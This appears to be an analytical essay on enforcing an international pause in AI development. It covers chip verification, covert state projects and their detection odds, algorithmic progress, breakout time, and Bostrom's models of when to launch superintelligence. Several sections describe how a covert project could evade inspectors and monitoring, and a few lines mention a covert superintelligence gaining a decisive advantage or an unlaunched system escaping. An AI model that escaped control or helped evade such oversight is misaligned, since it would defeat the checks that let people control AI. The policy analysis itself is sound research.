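Inspectors have to find chips and also check how known chips are used. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to check chip use, each of which could provide some assurance if the others failed. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying.

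With little preparation, states could start using the methods that rely on people, but how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The hardware methods still have unsolved technical problems. Baker and colleagues think a state could probably get around them until engineers have made substantial progress and other people have tried hard to break the results. They found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but don't say when all the solutions would work.

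*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that states cannot verify rules about computing in data centres today but could after about five years of serious effort. Under one of its schemes, states would install special monitoring hardware in data centres and build a shared data centre, trusted by both sides, to check the results without revealing secrets. Astral Codex Ten is more optimistic, estimating that the technology for Plan A would take one or two years. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

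Harack and colleagues' forecast deserves some weight because they chose pessimistic assumptions. For example, they assume that developers will learn to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones. But the verification studies are not fully independent of each other. Miles Brundage contributed to both, and Aaron Scher of MIRI contributed to the Oxford report and led the draft treaty. All the studies also assess designs, because nobody has yet run a complete system against a state trying to cheat.

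The new hardware would mostly help with data centres that inspectors already know about, because a sensor in a declared data centre cannot detect chips in an undeclared one. To find undeclared data centres, Baker and colleagues suggest inspections, supplier information, satellite or aerial images, and financial audits, all of which exist now. Governments could therefore start looking for hidden chips as soon as they agreed to a pause. In the meantime, they could switch off known chips and check that they stayed off, which MIRI describes as technically straightforward but costly.

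### Countries outside the agreement

A country that refuses to join a pause does not need to hide its chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If the current stock has the same distribution, about 8 million H100-equivalents are in other countries. A country with 1% of the world's chips would have about 440,000, nearly as many as the upper end of MIRI's original guess for all hidden chips. Persuading such countries to join could therefore matter more than finding the last hidden chips.

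MIRI proposes to attract other countries to the coalition with access to its data centres and help with monitoring costs. Countries that stayed out would be unable to buy new chips or chipmaking machines, and would find it harder to sell AI services abroad. If one of them seemed to be approaching superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware. MIRI expects this pressure to work because most countries with many chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both.

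The plan has weak points, several of which MIRI acknowledges. Researchers might move to a country outside the agreement. A member might secretly pay for work there, which would be harder to detect than a project at home. An outside country could keep improving its chips and algorithms, although MIRI thinks a country with little computing power would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

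MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat countries that pursue a forbidden technology. Sabotage and sanctions slowed Iran's nuclear programme, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, three years after it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it still has nuclear weapons. If a pause failed in the same way, there might be no chance to try again. A coalition that feared extinction would presumably use force sooner than the world did against North Korea, but a country with nuclear weapons would be dangerous to attack.

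### Criminal groups

In a discussion of the draft treaty, a commenter asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence. Cartels are rich and hard to defeat. The commenter expected that a ban would leave many useless chips for sale and tempt some AI researchers to work for criminals.

The MIRI researcher replied that the treaty lets people keep using chips under supervision, so owners would still have a legal market and little reason to sell to a cartel. Governments would also treat chip smuggling much like smuggling materials for nuclear or chemical weapons. Few people know how to train the most advanced models, and though some of them might defect, the researcher expects their colleagues and governments to put heavy pressure on them not to.

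A rich criminal organisation might be able to afford a small covert project. Ten thousand H100s at $40,000 each would cost $400 million, before buildings and electricity. It would be harder to run a site that needs about 7 megawatts for years without attracting the police or a foreign intelligence agency. Private groups have occasionally kept advanced projects secret, however. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, before the police shut its laboratories. Japan's police were capable but had little experience of looking for such weapons. A state is still the more likely sponsor of a large covert project, because it can protect the site and stop its own officials from investigating.

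### How long past secret programmes stayed hidden

States have run secret weapons programmes in breach of treaties, and the time it took to expose them gives some idea of how long a secret AI project could stay hidden during a pause. The table shows the time from when a programme first broke its treaty, or when construction of a secret site began, until outsiders had solid evidence of it. Some of the starting dates are approximate.

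| Programme | Years hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 14 (1975–1989) | A defector |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | 9 (1982–1991) | Defeat in war, then inspections and a defector |
| Syrian nuclear reactor | 6 (2001–2007) | Photographs obtained by Israeli intelligence |
| Iranian enrichment plant at Fordow | 3 (2006–2009) | Western intelligence |
| Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz | 2 (2000–2002) | An Iranian opposition group |

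The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most worrying case. The convention banning such weapons, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, had no inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and although American intelligence suspected a weapons laboratory, Western scientists argued about the cause for years. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme, in which tens of thousands of people had worked.

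Before the Gulf War, Iraq hid nuclear work from inspectors who regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. The inspectors saw only what Iraq had declared and missed secret work in other buildings on the same site. The International Atomic Energy Agency later sought wider powers, including the right to visit undeclared places and collect environmental samples. If inspectors during an AI pause could visit only declared data centres, they could miss undeclared ones in the same way.

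The five programmes stayed hidden for a total of about 34 years, which suggests that outsiders have about a 15% chance of exposing a secret programme each year. At that rate, a covert AI project would have roughly a one in five chance of staying hidden for ten years. The true chance of detection may be lower, because a list of exposed programmes leaves out any that nobody has discovered, or higher, because the Soviet programme faced no inspections and intelligence agencies knew about Fordow before they revealed it.

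Better monitoring should raise the rate. If each of Baker and colleagues' six methods had a 20% chance of catching a covert project in a given year, and they worked independently, there would be a 74% chance that at least one caught it that year. But they would not be fully independent. A government that can keep thousands of employees quiet can probably also prepare them for interviews, and it would try to mislead spies and inspectors at the same time.

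A covert AI project would be easier to detect than germ warfare in some ways. A biological weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory and buy much of the same equipment, while AI chips come from a handful of factories and use a lot of power in large numbers. In that respect, AI is closer to uranium enrichment, which also depends on specialised equipment. But enrichment leaves traces of uranium that inspectors can find years later by wiping surfaces with a cloth, and a computer leaves no comparable trace after it is removed.

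### Whether the hidden stock would shrink

Chips wear out, so a covert project that couldn't replace them would slowly lose computing power. Epoch AI thinks an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. MIRI's researcher also expects the hidden stock to shrink but knows of no good estimate of how quickly chips fail. Companies probably retire many chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, and a covert project that couldn't get newer chips would keep using its old ones for longer.

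Suppose a project starts with N₀ chips, which last L years on average and fail at a constant rate, and that it secretly obtains s new ones each year. After t years it has

N(t) = sL + (N₀ − sL)e^(−t/L)

The table starts from 660,000 H100-equivalents and shows how many would be left, with no new chips and with 20,000 a year.

| Years into the pause | Chips last 5 years, none added | Chips last 10 years, none added | Chips last 5 years, 20,000 added a year | Chips last 10 years, 20,000 added a year |
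|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243,000 | 400,000 | 306,000 | 479,000 |
| 10 | 89,000 | 243,000 | 176,000 | 369,000 |
| 20 | 12,000 | 89,000 | 110,000 | 262,000 |
| 30 | 2,000 | 33,000 | 101,000 | 223,000 |

In every column the stock of chips falls for the first 30 years, but secret production makes a large difference later. If chips last five years, a project with no new chips has almost none left after three decades, while one that secretly makes 20,000 a year settles at about 100,000, however many it hid at the start. A thorough initial search therefore matters most for a pause of a decade or two, but for a pause of fifty years or more, it matters much more whether inspectors can prevent secret production.

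Adding 20,000 chips a year would be difficult at first. That is less than 0.2% of the roughly 12 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide in 2025, but about a tenth of the most that American officials thought Huawei could make that year. Inspectors who counted components at every known factory would probably notice a loss that large. A secret factory would need its own lithography machines, and the few companies that can build the best ones would be under inspection too.

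It is much harder to be confident about the fiftieth year. Manufacturing methods spread, and many companies may by then be able to build equipment that only one can build today. A government with decades to prepare could build a factory for less advanced chips and compensate by using more of them, though it would have to hide more buildings and more electricity use. The number of chips also becomes a poorer guide to the danger as algorithms improve.

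## How long a secret project would need

A hidden stock of chips can become more dangerous without growing, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. A stock that is far too small to train a dangerous model when a pause begins may be large enough a decade or two later. How soon that happens depends mostly on whether a pause can slow research as well as training.

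### A requirement that shrinks

Suppose a covert project has too little computing power by a factor of F, and the amount it needs falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the shortfall is F/gᵗ. The project has enough when the shortfall reaches 1, which takes

t = ln F / ln g

years. A project that starts a thousand times short needs about 6 years if g is 3 and about 26 years if g is 1.3.

| Yearly fall in the requirement (g) | 10 times short | 100 times short | 1,000 times short |
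|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 9 years | 18 years | 26 years |
| 1.6 | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| 3 | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60 | 7 months | 13 months | 20 months |

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the shortfall, so a better search for chips adds less time than one might hope. If inspectors find nine-tenths of the hidden stock, the project's shortfall grows tenfold, which delays it by about nine years if g is 1.3 but only two if g is 3. If a project starts a thousand times short, cutting g from 3 to 1.3 would delay it by 20 years.

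A longer wait also gives investigators more chances to find a secret project. Past secret weapons programmes suggest that such a project has about a 15% chance of being exposed each year. At that rate, it has a 38% chance of staying hidden for 6 years and less than a 2% chance for 26 years.

The formula assumes a constant stock of chips, but hidden chips wear out. If they last L years on average and the project cannot replace them, ln g in the formula becomes ln g − 1/L. With g at 1.3 and chips that last ten years, the wait grows from 26 years to about 43. With chips that last five years, the formula gives more than a century, and the last chip would fail long before then. The stock therefore grows more dangerous only if algorithms improve faster than chips fail. For five-year chips, g must be above about 1.22, and if g is 3, wear adds only about a year and a half to the wait.

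Better hardware helps a project that can get new chips. If each year's chips did 1.4 times as much work for the same money as the previous year's (an illustrative figure), the shortfall would shrink by a factor of 1.3 × 1.4 a year, and the project would need less than 12 years instead of 26.

### How quickly algorithms improve

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A secret project with a thousandth of the computing power it needs would therefore have enough after about six years at the lower rate, or less than two at the higher. If such progress continued until a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, Barnett thinks governments could probably no longer control AI by controlling chips.

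Those rates come from a world in which thousands of researchers share ideas and companies test them on millions of chips. A secret project would have far fewer researchers to share ideas and far fewer chips to test them on. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the plan's authors imagined a secret project that improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 during ten years of worldwide shutdown. That is a g of 1.26 to 1.58, which would close a thousandfold gap in 15 to 30 years. The author offered this as a story, not an estimate, but it shows why 1.3 is a reasonable guess for a small team working alone.

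If discoveries made elsewhere are only useful in very large training runs, they would help such a team less than the historical rates suggest. Another participant in the discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, most of the efficiency improvements found outside secret projects would be of little use on a small cluster.

Algorithms probably still have a lot of room to improve, though not without limit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* considers an AI system that can automate AI research and takes 10²⁸ operations to train. It estimates that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. The same system would then need 10²⁴ operations, the most that the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow for a training run. A hundred H100s could do that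 in under ten months. Forethought estimates the total room for improvement at between a millionfold and 10¹⁶-fold, but acknowledges that this involves a fair amount of guesswork.

The same example shows how uncertain F is. A training run of 10²⁸ operations would take about 14 months with 660,000 H100s, one of the larger estimates of what a state could hide, and nearly 80 years with 10,000. A state near the top of the range might therefore have enough chips for the final training run from the start. It would still need to do research to work out what to train, and that research also uses a great deal of computing power.

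### Why one year of work might take more than ten

The AI Futures Project calculates that a project using the hidden 1.5% of the world's computing power would need "somewhere north of a decade" to start an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten. In *AI 2040*, the pause takes full effect in early 2030, and a race without a deal would reach superintelligence in 2031. As one reader understood the scenario, China's covert project takes until about 2043 to build AI that outperforms top human experts, and until 2044 to reach superintelligence. The reader was baffled that it would need more than ten years to do one year of work, especially when the plan requires companies to publish their research.

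A co-author replied that progress depends heavily on computing power, and a covert project would have very little. In the scenario, the project has about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents. Roughly half of the world's total was used for AI research before the deal, so the project has about one two-hundredth of the computing power that was driving progress then.

A simple calculation gives a similar answer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of pause agreements, assumes that companies have to quadruple their research computing to double the pace of progress. If so, a secret project with 200 times less computing power would need about 14 years to make the progress that companies make in one.

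However, the answer depends on what the covert project is compared with. The team has also estimated that it would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that a leading company had before the deal. On the same assumption, that would slow progress by a factor of only about 5.5. This comparison is better if one leading company could have finished the job alone, while the factor of 200 is better if each company relied on discoveries by all the others. Either way, the reader's objection fails in its simplest form, because a year of work at full speed would take much longer with a small fraction of the chips. But the time needed could easily be about six years rather than "more than a decade".

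The reader's point about published research is harder to answer. The author accepted that it matters how much algorithmic progress leaks to the covert project, and said this was one of the main reasons Plan A relies more on adding chips than on improving algorithms. But the plan still expects some algorithmic progress, and a state with hidden chips would get it without doing the research.

The reader also worried that a pause would erase the leading companies' head start. If every company reached the same cap and the deal then collapsed, dozens of laboratories could try for superintelligence instead of one. The author answered that by 2040, better lie detectors and ways of checking AI use without exposing private data would make people very confident that no secret project existed. This answer addresses cheating late in the pause, but it does little to restore the lead if the deal collapses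 openly.

*Additional research for Plan A* reports that many members of the team behind its model had different intuitions about covert projects, and that the team remains substantially uncertain. The team's best guess is that a covert project has about a 10% chance of reaching top-expert level undetected before 2040. It thinks the deal has about a 50% chance of dissolving or becoming much weaker by then, so it considers an open breakdown the greater danger.

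### Slowing the research itself

Limits on chips would do little to slow research. MIRI cites an early study of recent AI innovations, which found that researchers had developed and tested about two-thirds of them with less computing power than that of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $640,000. About two-thirds of the innovations also took fewer than 10²² operations to test, which 16 H100s could perform in 18 days. Even perfectly enforced limits on chips would therefore have prevented only about a third of these advances.

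Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a covert project would eventually need to test its methods at scale. For this reason, MIRI proposes a list of approved techniques. Anyone who used monitored chips to train a model with more than 10²² operations would have to show inspectors the code, and an unapproved method would be evidence of forbidden research. A covert project could still run large tests on hidden chips, but it would have to take those chips away from other work.

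The other approach is to watch people. Top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff between them, and MIRI says the researchers critical to progress probably number in the hundreds. A MIRI researcher guesses that if the top 500 stopped, algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate. A thousandfold gap that closes in just over 6 years at a g of 3 would then take three times as long, or about 19 years.

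Governments could interview those people regularly and place auditors inside their companies. In one example from MIRI, OpenAI becomes a company that only builds products from existing models, and American and Chinese auditors work there permanently to check that it does nothing else. The American nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at each power plant. A secret programme would also find it hard to recruit famous researchers without anybody noticing they had gone.

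Barnett thinks a pause of more than a few months would need at least some limits on research, but describes several ways those limits could fail. Researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A state might keep inspectors away from its classified research for reasons unrelated to AI, and then be unable to prove it was complying. MIRI has not yet settled on a definition of the research it wants to ban. A ban that covered only today's kind of AI could miss a new kind that needed far fewer chips.

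Research that makes AI safer is difficult to separate from research that makes it more capable. One Plan A author thinks it is probably impossible to solve alignment without improving algorithms as a side effect. A ban strict enough to hold g close to 1 might therefore slow the fall in transition risk that is the main reason for waiting.

Plan A is meant to weaken the incentive for capability research by requiring companies to publish every advance. Companies could not profit by keeping advances secret, so they should spend less on looking for them. A podcast host suggested to Romeo Dean, one of the plan's authors, that openness might instead encourage research, because publishing attracts good researchers, as DeepMind and OpenAI found in their early years. According to a commenter on *AI 2040*, Dean found this compelling and said that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have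 to come from regulation.

Another commenter doubted that regulators could do it. He imagined an Indian company that trains a model on a new dataset. The model seems slightly smarter, but no standard test shows it. By the time American officials have talked to Indian officials, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a slightly better chatbot. He expected this kind of regulation to slow progress by at most a factor of two. He had much more confidence that governments could control chips and factories, which are physical objects.

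A third commenter wanted to go further and make it a crime to share certain discoveries. Governments have long restricted publication about nuclear weapons and military radar. Under this proposal, American and Chinese officials would sit in each other's laboratories, so both governments would still learn of any breakthrough. A reply pointed out that if somebody found a way to build superintelligence with very few chips, both governments would have the method, and each could use it without the other knowing. Secrecy would protect the pause from criminals and small countries, but not from the two states best able to run a covert project.

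### When AI does the research

Watching 500 people works only while AI progress depends on human researchers. MIRI assumed in its proposals that humans still did most AI research and AI was not yet driving progress. It said research restrictions would be harder to verify if that changed, and this was one of its main reasons for wanting a pause soon.

By the end of 2026, the assumption needs some revision. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, and Anthropic uses new models to help build their successors, but AI does not yet do the research by itself.

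Kokotajlo's median forecast in his interview with 80,000 Hours was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He relies partly on measurements by METR, a group that tests AI models, which show that the coding tasks AI can finish alone have been getting exponentially longer for years. The latest models are too capable for METR's test to measure well, so it is hard to tell whether the trend is speeding up. AI needs a great deal of data to learn something new, which could be an obstacle, but he thinks this matters less in AI research, where developers can generate huge amounts of data. If he is right, a deal signed in 2029, as in Plan A, would come too late for restrictions that rely on watching human researchers.

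Partial automation already makes it easier to cheat on a pause, because a covert project that can hand its engineering to AI needs fewer employees and so has fewer people who might defect or talk. The project would still benefit from recruiting some of the few hundred people with the best ideas, so monitoring them remains useful for now.

Full automation of AI research would make inspectors' work much harder. Barnett points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. A state that secretly kept a copy of a model able to do AI research could improve its algorithms in a building too small for satellites to notice, although it would still need chips for the experiments. Governments could not easily solve this by agreeing to delete the model, because no state could prove to another that it had destroyed every copy. The best openly available models take up about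 one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett therefore wants governments to stop anyone from training such models.

### A frozen world or a slowly advancing one

A covert project will eventually overtake everyone else if they have stopped, however slowly it moves, as long as its algorithms improve faster than its chips fail. If the others are still advancing, it also has to move faster than they do. This difference is a large part of the AI Futures Project's case for a slowdown instead of a shutdown. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects in Plan A.

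In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one author compared how a secret project with 100,000 chips would fare under Plan A and under a shutdown. Under Plan A, the project would gain little advantage because other countries would have better AI. Under a shutdown, the world might still be arguing in 2040 about how to restart. By then the secret project might be a few years from automating AI research, with superintelligence a few years after that, and nobody would have an AI capable of resisting it.

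The person he was answering had proposed a much harsher shutdown, in which governments destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. He thought rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years. He also worried less about cheating, because he thought spies had a more than 70% chance of discovering a covert project and that governments that had blown up their own factories would not hesitate to bomb it. He expected most of the project's chips to fail within about five years. Even a successful project would have few robots, factories or other computers to take over, whereas a secretly superior AI in Plan A would have many.

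That last argument is good, and it weakens the case for a slow advance more than the AI Futures Project's comparison suggests. A covert AI slightly behind the open ones is probably harmless, but one that gets slightly ahead is far more dangerous in a highly automated world than in one with hardly any advanced chips. The exception is an AI capable enough to build what it needs from almost nothing, which the commenter accepted would be bad in either world.

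Under Plan A, the open projects also pause for about five years in the mid-2030s, when they reach the level of top human experts. A covert project could catch up with them during that time. It would have further to catch up than under a shutdown, but once it did, it would be much closer to superintelligence. Each step of the open projects' advance also carries some risk that a shutdown would avoid.

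The author did not treat his example as decisive. He called the harsher shutdown "plausibly as good or better than Plan A" and said it was not obvious what results his team's models would give. The choice seems to depend mainly on g. If a small isolated team could improve its algorithms only 1.2-fold a year, its chips would fail faster than its methods improved, and a shutdown that also prevented secret chip production could last for many decades. If the team could improve them 3-fold a year, a shutdown would become dangerous within about a decade, and keeping the open projects ahead would matter much more.

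### Setting the cap by breakout time

A pause needs an upper limit on AI capability. This limit could be set by breakout time, which is how long a violator would need to get from what the treaty permits to something gravely dangerous. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took this approach, aiming to keep Iran at least one year from a bomb so that other countries would have time to notice a violation and respond. Setting the limit at the most capable model that seems safe might not leave enough time, because the owner of a safe model can still be only a few months from a dangerous one.

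AI would probably need a longer margin than uranium enrichment, because AI progress speeds up as models begin to help with research and is therefore harder to predict. If experts estimated the breakout time at three years and were wrong by a factor of three, governments would still have a year. They could lengthen the breakout time by lowering the limits on model capability or the number of chips, and could tighten either limit if somebody leaked a better algorithm.

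In Gan's model, one country is six months behind another and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower runs out of those ideas and needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. If both stop and the follower resumes in secret, the leader would have roughly 12 months to find out and respond.

But in the model, both countries also keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. After two years of pause, the follower could cover the same distance in 5.7 months. The leader then has to spend more on monitoring to catch cheating in time. Gan calculates that after about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable. If both sides commit to safety research that the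 other can verify, the agreement lasts about 25 months. None of these changes alone comes near the five-year pause in Plan A.

Gan presents the numbers as an illustration and assumes that the number of chips keeps growing. If a treaty froze that number, the breakout time would still shrink, though more slowly, because algorithms would keep improving.

The hardest part is dealing with models that already exist. If today's best models leave too short a breakout time, governments would have to return to less capable ones, and some advocates of this approach would delete the most capable. Deletion would help somewhat even though nobody could verify it fully, because most laboratories and criminals would lose access. It could not remove the models that anyone can already download, which are only some months behind the best.

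### Running a shadow project

Nobody can estimate a breakout time without knowing how fast a secret team could improve its algorithms, and nobody would know that after research had been banned for years. Critics of the draft treaty raised this problem with MIRI. One answer is for the international authorities to run their own project under close supervision, with only as many chips as they think a secret project might have, and see how far it gets.

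MIRI's researcher had mixed feelings about the idea. Sometimes it sounded to him like asking "the good guys" to "chase a ghost off of a cliff", and sometimes like the ordinary practice of hiring people to attack your own computer network. He argued that if the authorities could safely supervise work towards superintelligence, the world would hardly need the ban. But he thought total ignorance would also be dangerous, particularly after a decade or more, and he left the question to the people who negotiate the treaty.

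The team could get some of the information at much lower risk, without building anything more capable than existing models. Each year, it could measure how much less computing power it needed to reproduce an old and harmless model, such as DeepSeek-R1. That would give a direct estimate of g, but would reveal less about breakthroughs that matter only for more capable systems. The team would also still be inventing more efficient algorithms, which somebody could steal, so the authorities would have to guard its results at least as closely as the chips.

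A single shadow project could also mislead the authorities. If it made little progress in ten years, a covert team might still have made more through luck or talent. If it made a breakthrough, the authorities would learn that a covert team could be close to superintelligence, but not whether such a team existed. They would also have a very dangerous algorithm in their own laboratory, and might have to choose between searching harder, lowering the cap and ending the pause early.

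## How the answer changes with whose lives count

So far, the best launch date has been the one that gives humanity the best chance of surviving. That standard leaves out the people who die of old age and disease during the wait, some of whom a superintelligence might have cured. Whether their deaths should affect the date is a moral question. On the impersonal view, people who could live in the future count as much as people alive now, so the best date depends almost entirely on humanity's chance of surviving. On the person-affecting view, only existing people count, and ordinary causes of death threaten them far more than nuclear war or pandemics do. In the worked case, switching from the impersonal to the person-affecting view moves the best launch date from 39 years away to about nine.

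### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) calculated how many possible lives are lost to delay on the impersonal view. If ten billion people could live around each of the roughly ten trillion stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, every second of delay in settling those stars would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters much more than the speed of technological development. Because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades would lose only a minute fraction of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

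If humanity's future would last a billion years, 1% of it is 10 million years. The 39-year wait in the worked case loses about four millionths of 1% of that future.

This result applies to a pause only if the pause lowers total existential risk by a percentage point, counting the risk that people run while they wait. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, ten years of waiting would cancel that reduction, and at 0.01% a year, a hundred years would. Even if only natural disasters remained, at the upper estimate of one in 870,000 a year, waiting would cancel it in less than 9,000 years. A delay of 10 million years would be worthwhile only if background risk were below about one in a billion per year.

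These figures assume that a launch today would almost certainly succeed. If it had a 50% chance of failing, a catastrophe during the wait would destroy only half as much expected value, so a one-percentage-point gain in the chance of success would offset about 20 years of catastrophe risk at 0.1% a year.

On the impersonal view, therefore, delay itself matters very little, but the risk of waiting is no smaller. Binder applied this view to humanity as a whole in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and he was surprised how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be rational to take.

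Bostrom already saw in 2003 that someone who cared only about existing people would reach a different answer. That person would want people alive now to live long enough to enjoy a flourishing future. They would therefore have to weigh the risk of those people dying of old age against the risk of extinction, and would care more about speed.

### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom's 2026 working paper does that calculation. Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person alive today can expect to live about 40 more years. He assumes that an aligned superintelligence would let everybody stay as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying is roughly 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as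 long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter pointed out that this formula gives the same score to a 97% chance of killing everybody as to killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would refuse to kill 97% of humanity for that reward, and a 97% chance of extinction is arguably worse, because it would probably leave nobody to carry on.

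Bostrom replied that he meant to show only that, under the model's assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected outcomes were identical. His reply is fair, but the formula also leaves out the most obvious alternative, launching later when it is safer.

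### The best date for people now alive

Bostrom adds that alternative in his next model, which works much like Binder's but replaces background risk with ordinary mortality. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the chance after a successful one (1/1,400). If transition risk shrinks at rate k, the risk worth accepting at launch is

r* = (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀)

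In the worked example, transition risk starts at 50% and shrinks at 10% a year. The formula then gives an acceptable risk of about 19%, which takes a little over nine years to reach. The table compares the two standards, using a background risk of 0.1% a year for humanity and Bostrom's 2.5% for individuals.

| Years of waiting | Chance that humanity survives and launches safely | Chance that a person now alive lives to see a safe launch |
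|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 81% | 64% |
| 20 | 91% | 57% |
| 39 | 95% | 37% |
| 100 | 90% | 8% |

Launching after ten years leaves humanity 14 percentage points worse off than launching on its best date, and waiting 39 years leaves the people now alive 27 points worse off than launching on theirs. Someone unsure which standard is right might choose about 20 years, which is four points worse than the best date by one standard and seven points worse by the other.

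The model's best wait is probably too short, because the model assumes a constant 2.5% chance of death every year. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the next twelve months. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the population. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. With a constant death rate of 0.75%, the best wait in the worked case would be about 21 years. The true answer is somewhat shorter, since today's population will age during the wait.

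### Discounting and caution

In the basic model, a year of life a thousand years from now counts as much as one next year. Bostrom then relaxes this and other assumptions. The table gives the wait he finds best in each case when safety research cuts transition risk by 10% a year. The changes accumulate from row to row.

| Assumption | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
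| Later years count less, by 3% a year | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years matter less to people who already have many | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting matters more than these rows show. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. A successful launch then less than doubles the value of a person's remaining life, compared with multiplying it by 35 without discounting. The 97% limit from the simple comparison drops to about 44%.

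If safety research is also slow, the waits can become very long. With a 50% risk that shrinks by 1% a year, discounting changes the advice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. With an 80% risk that shrinks by 0.1% a year, the best wait is 612 years, so nobody alive today would live to see the launch. A person-affecting view therefore favours haste when people place a high value on a very long life or expect life after the launch to be much better, but it can otherwise favour a long wait.

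The last row of the table accounts for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom therefore assumes that each additional year of life adds less value than the one before. People this cautious would still launch once the transition risk fell to about 21%, if it started at 50% and fell by 10% a year. That is about twenty times the risk at which someone taking the impersonal view would launch in the worked case.

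### A short pause near the end

Bostrom does not conclude that developers should launch as soon as they can, because he expects a burst of safety progress after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he does not distinguish sharply from superintelligence). In one scenario, research on the finished system cuts transition risk at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, then 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

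If such a system existed today, the best pause before launching it would be 3.6 months if it had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends exactly when research moves from one phase to a slower one. Their lengths mostly reflect his guesses about how long each burst of progress would last, for which he gives reasons but no data.

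In the model, it is often better to build the system faster, too. Suppose AGI would normally take ten years, the risk today is 20%, and safety research cuts it by 5% a year until then. If people could choose the date freely, the best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

Many campaigners instead want a pause to begin well before anybody has such a system. If Bostrom is right about when research is most productive, their pause would add less safety per year. But his plan requires developers who have just raced to build a dangerous machine to leave it unused while their competitors catch up. He likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to work on safety, but notes that current leads last only a few months. The scenario above also assumes that an unlaunched system adds no danger, although somebody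 might steal it or it might escape.

He models a more dangerous world by doubling the death rate once AGI exists, as could happen if near-AGI systems help people make bioweapons or provoke a war. The best pause at an 80% risk then falls from 6.3 years to 2.6. If medicine advanced enough without superintelligence to give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause would instead grow to 18 years, or 34 with a lower discount rate. He thinks a sudden change in the death rate would more likely be for the worse, since new medicines need long trials before they reach many people.

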